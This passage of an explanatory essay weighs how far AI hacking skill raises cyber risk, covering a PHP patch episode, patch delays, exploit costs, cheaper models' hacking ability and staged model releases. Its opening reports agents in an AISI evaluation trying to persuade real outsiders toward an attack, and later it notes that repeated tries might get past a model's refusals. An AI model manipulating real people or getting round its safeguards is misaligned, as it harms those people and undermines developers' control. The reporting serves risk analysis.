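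AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some attempts, faulty instructions led the agent to think that no legitimate solution existed. AISI can't yet tell when, or whether, the agents understood that the people were real. The plan failed at persuasion, a skill in which AI has beaten champion debaters. A maintainer whose job includes distrusting strangers' code is probably harder to persuade than a paid volunteer discussing public policy.

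### Two flaws in PHP

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

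The decoys show that attackers had working exploits within five days. The lack of reported mass attacks could mean that website owners installed the fixes quickly, attackers were slow or selective, or victims had not yet noticed. In any case, defenders used AI to find the flaws before any known attack used them, as one would hope if finding flaws helps both sides.

### The disasters that have not come

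Saxe thinks AI models are already superhuman at finding bugs, but he doubts that this has done much damage so far. For more than twenty years, military planners have talked about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack on computers with the effect of a major military strike, but none has happened. In one of his examples, Russian hackers cut the power to a couple hundred thousand Ukrainians, and the operators restored it within about four hours by switching to manual control.

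Criminals also have cheaper methods than zero-days. Saxe says attackers most often get into a network by deceiving someone, and otherwise tend to exploit known bugs. AI can improve the writing in a fraudulent email, but many people already fell for badly written ones. He sees no reason for ransomware gangs to adopt AI faster than consulting firms do.

AI has also helped defenders fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Saxe, including thousands that Google found in, as he recalls, its Chrome browser. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in within hours instead of days. The US government delayed the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6 because of their hacking skills, but Saxe thinks an earlier release would have done more good than harm.

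The record so far counts against the idea that great skill at hacking leads straight to disaster. But it covers very little time with the models in question, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April 2026 and restricted access to it. The record is also incomplete, because Saxe points out that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI. He is trying to set up an organization to track the risk for that reason.

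Harm could also come from growth in ordinary cybercrime rather than a single disaster. Saxe cites estimates that cybercrime costs between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year, and guesses that this has grown by about 10% a year, a rate at which it would triple in eleven to twelve years. As a rough comparison, he says that coding agents may have made programmers three times as productive and that AI might do the same for criminals within a few years. If the damage rose in proportion, cybercrime would grow as much in those few years as it otherwise would in more than a decade.

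### Slow patches and cheap copies

A flaw remains useful to attackers until the people who run the software install the fix. The NotPetya attack exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. The median time before mass exploitation appeared was five days.

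AI will probably shorten the five days more easily than the 55. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Astra is good at writing exploits for known flaws. Installing the fix depends on people, who have to test it, schedule it and sometimes shut down a machine that a business relies on. The tens of thousands of fixes that Saxe mentions protect only the computers whose owners have installed them, and some may help attackers break into the rest.

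An attack on common software can also be reused. If developing an exploit costs F, running it once costs c and it works on N targets, the cost per target is

F/N + c

An exploit that costs $10,000 to develop and works on 50,000 servers costs 20 cents per server, plus the cost of running it against each one. A patch is just as cheap to copy, but every owner has to decide to install it.

Attackers don't need the best models. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), the journalist Derek Johnson describes tests by XBOW in which cheaper models, including some whose weights anyone can download, did well at many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models tended to get lost on long tasks. Because they cost less, a user can run them more often. A model that finds a particular flaw in 20% of its attempts would have an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten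 attempts (1 − 0.8^10), if the attempts are independent. In practice, a model's attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower.

Johnson also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266. The larger of the two token totals he gives is 27 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists Mythos 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so the search would cost at most $1,350, or about $5 per vulnerability. Unless that total leaves something out, many criminal groups could afford this, although Johnson writes that few people or organizations could.

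Saxe accepts much of this reply. He expects that within 12 to 18 months a model running on modest hardware could automate attacks fairly well. Banks and large technology companies have hundreds of security staff, but a regional hospital group may have only one or two people who know anything about security, and criminals already prefer such victims. Saxe is mainly skeptical about the harm so far, while the case for premise 6 mainly concerns what happens once many people have these models.

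### How long defenders have

Developers try to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer requests about hacking and some other topics. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Organizations can now apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

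OpenAI similarly planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first. When it tested attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker might still get help by trying more than once.

The head start ends when a model without such restrictions becomes about as good. Saxe expects governments to train open-weight models, such as China's GLM and Kimi, further for hacking, and says he would be interested in doing so if he worked at the NSA. If that takes six months, a browser maker that releases fixes every few weeks can use the time to fix vulnerabilities, but a hospital can't if its equipment runs on software that nobody updates any more.
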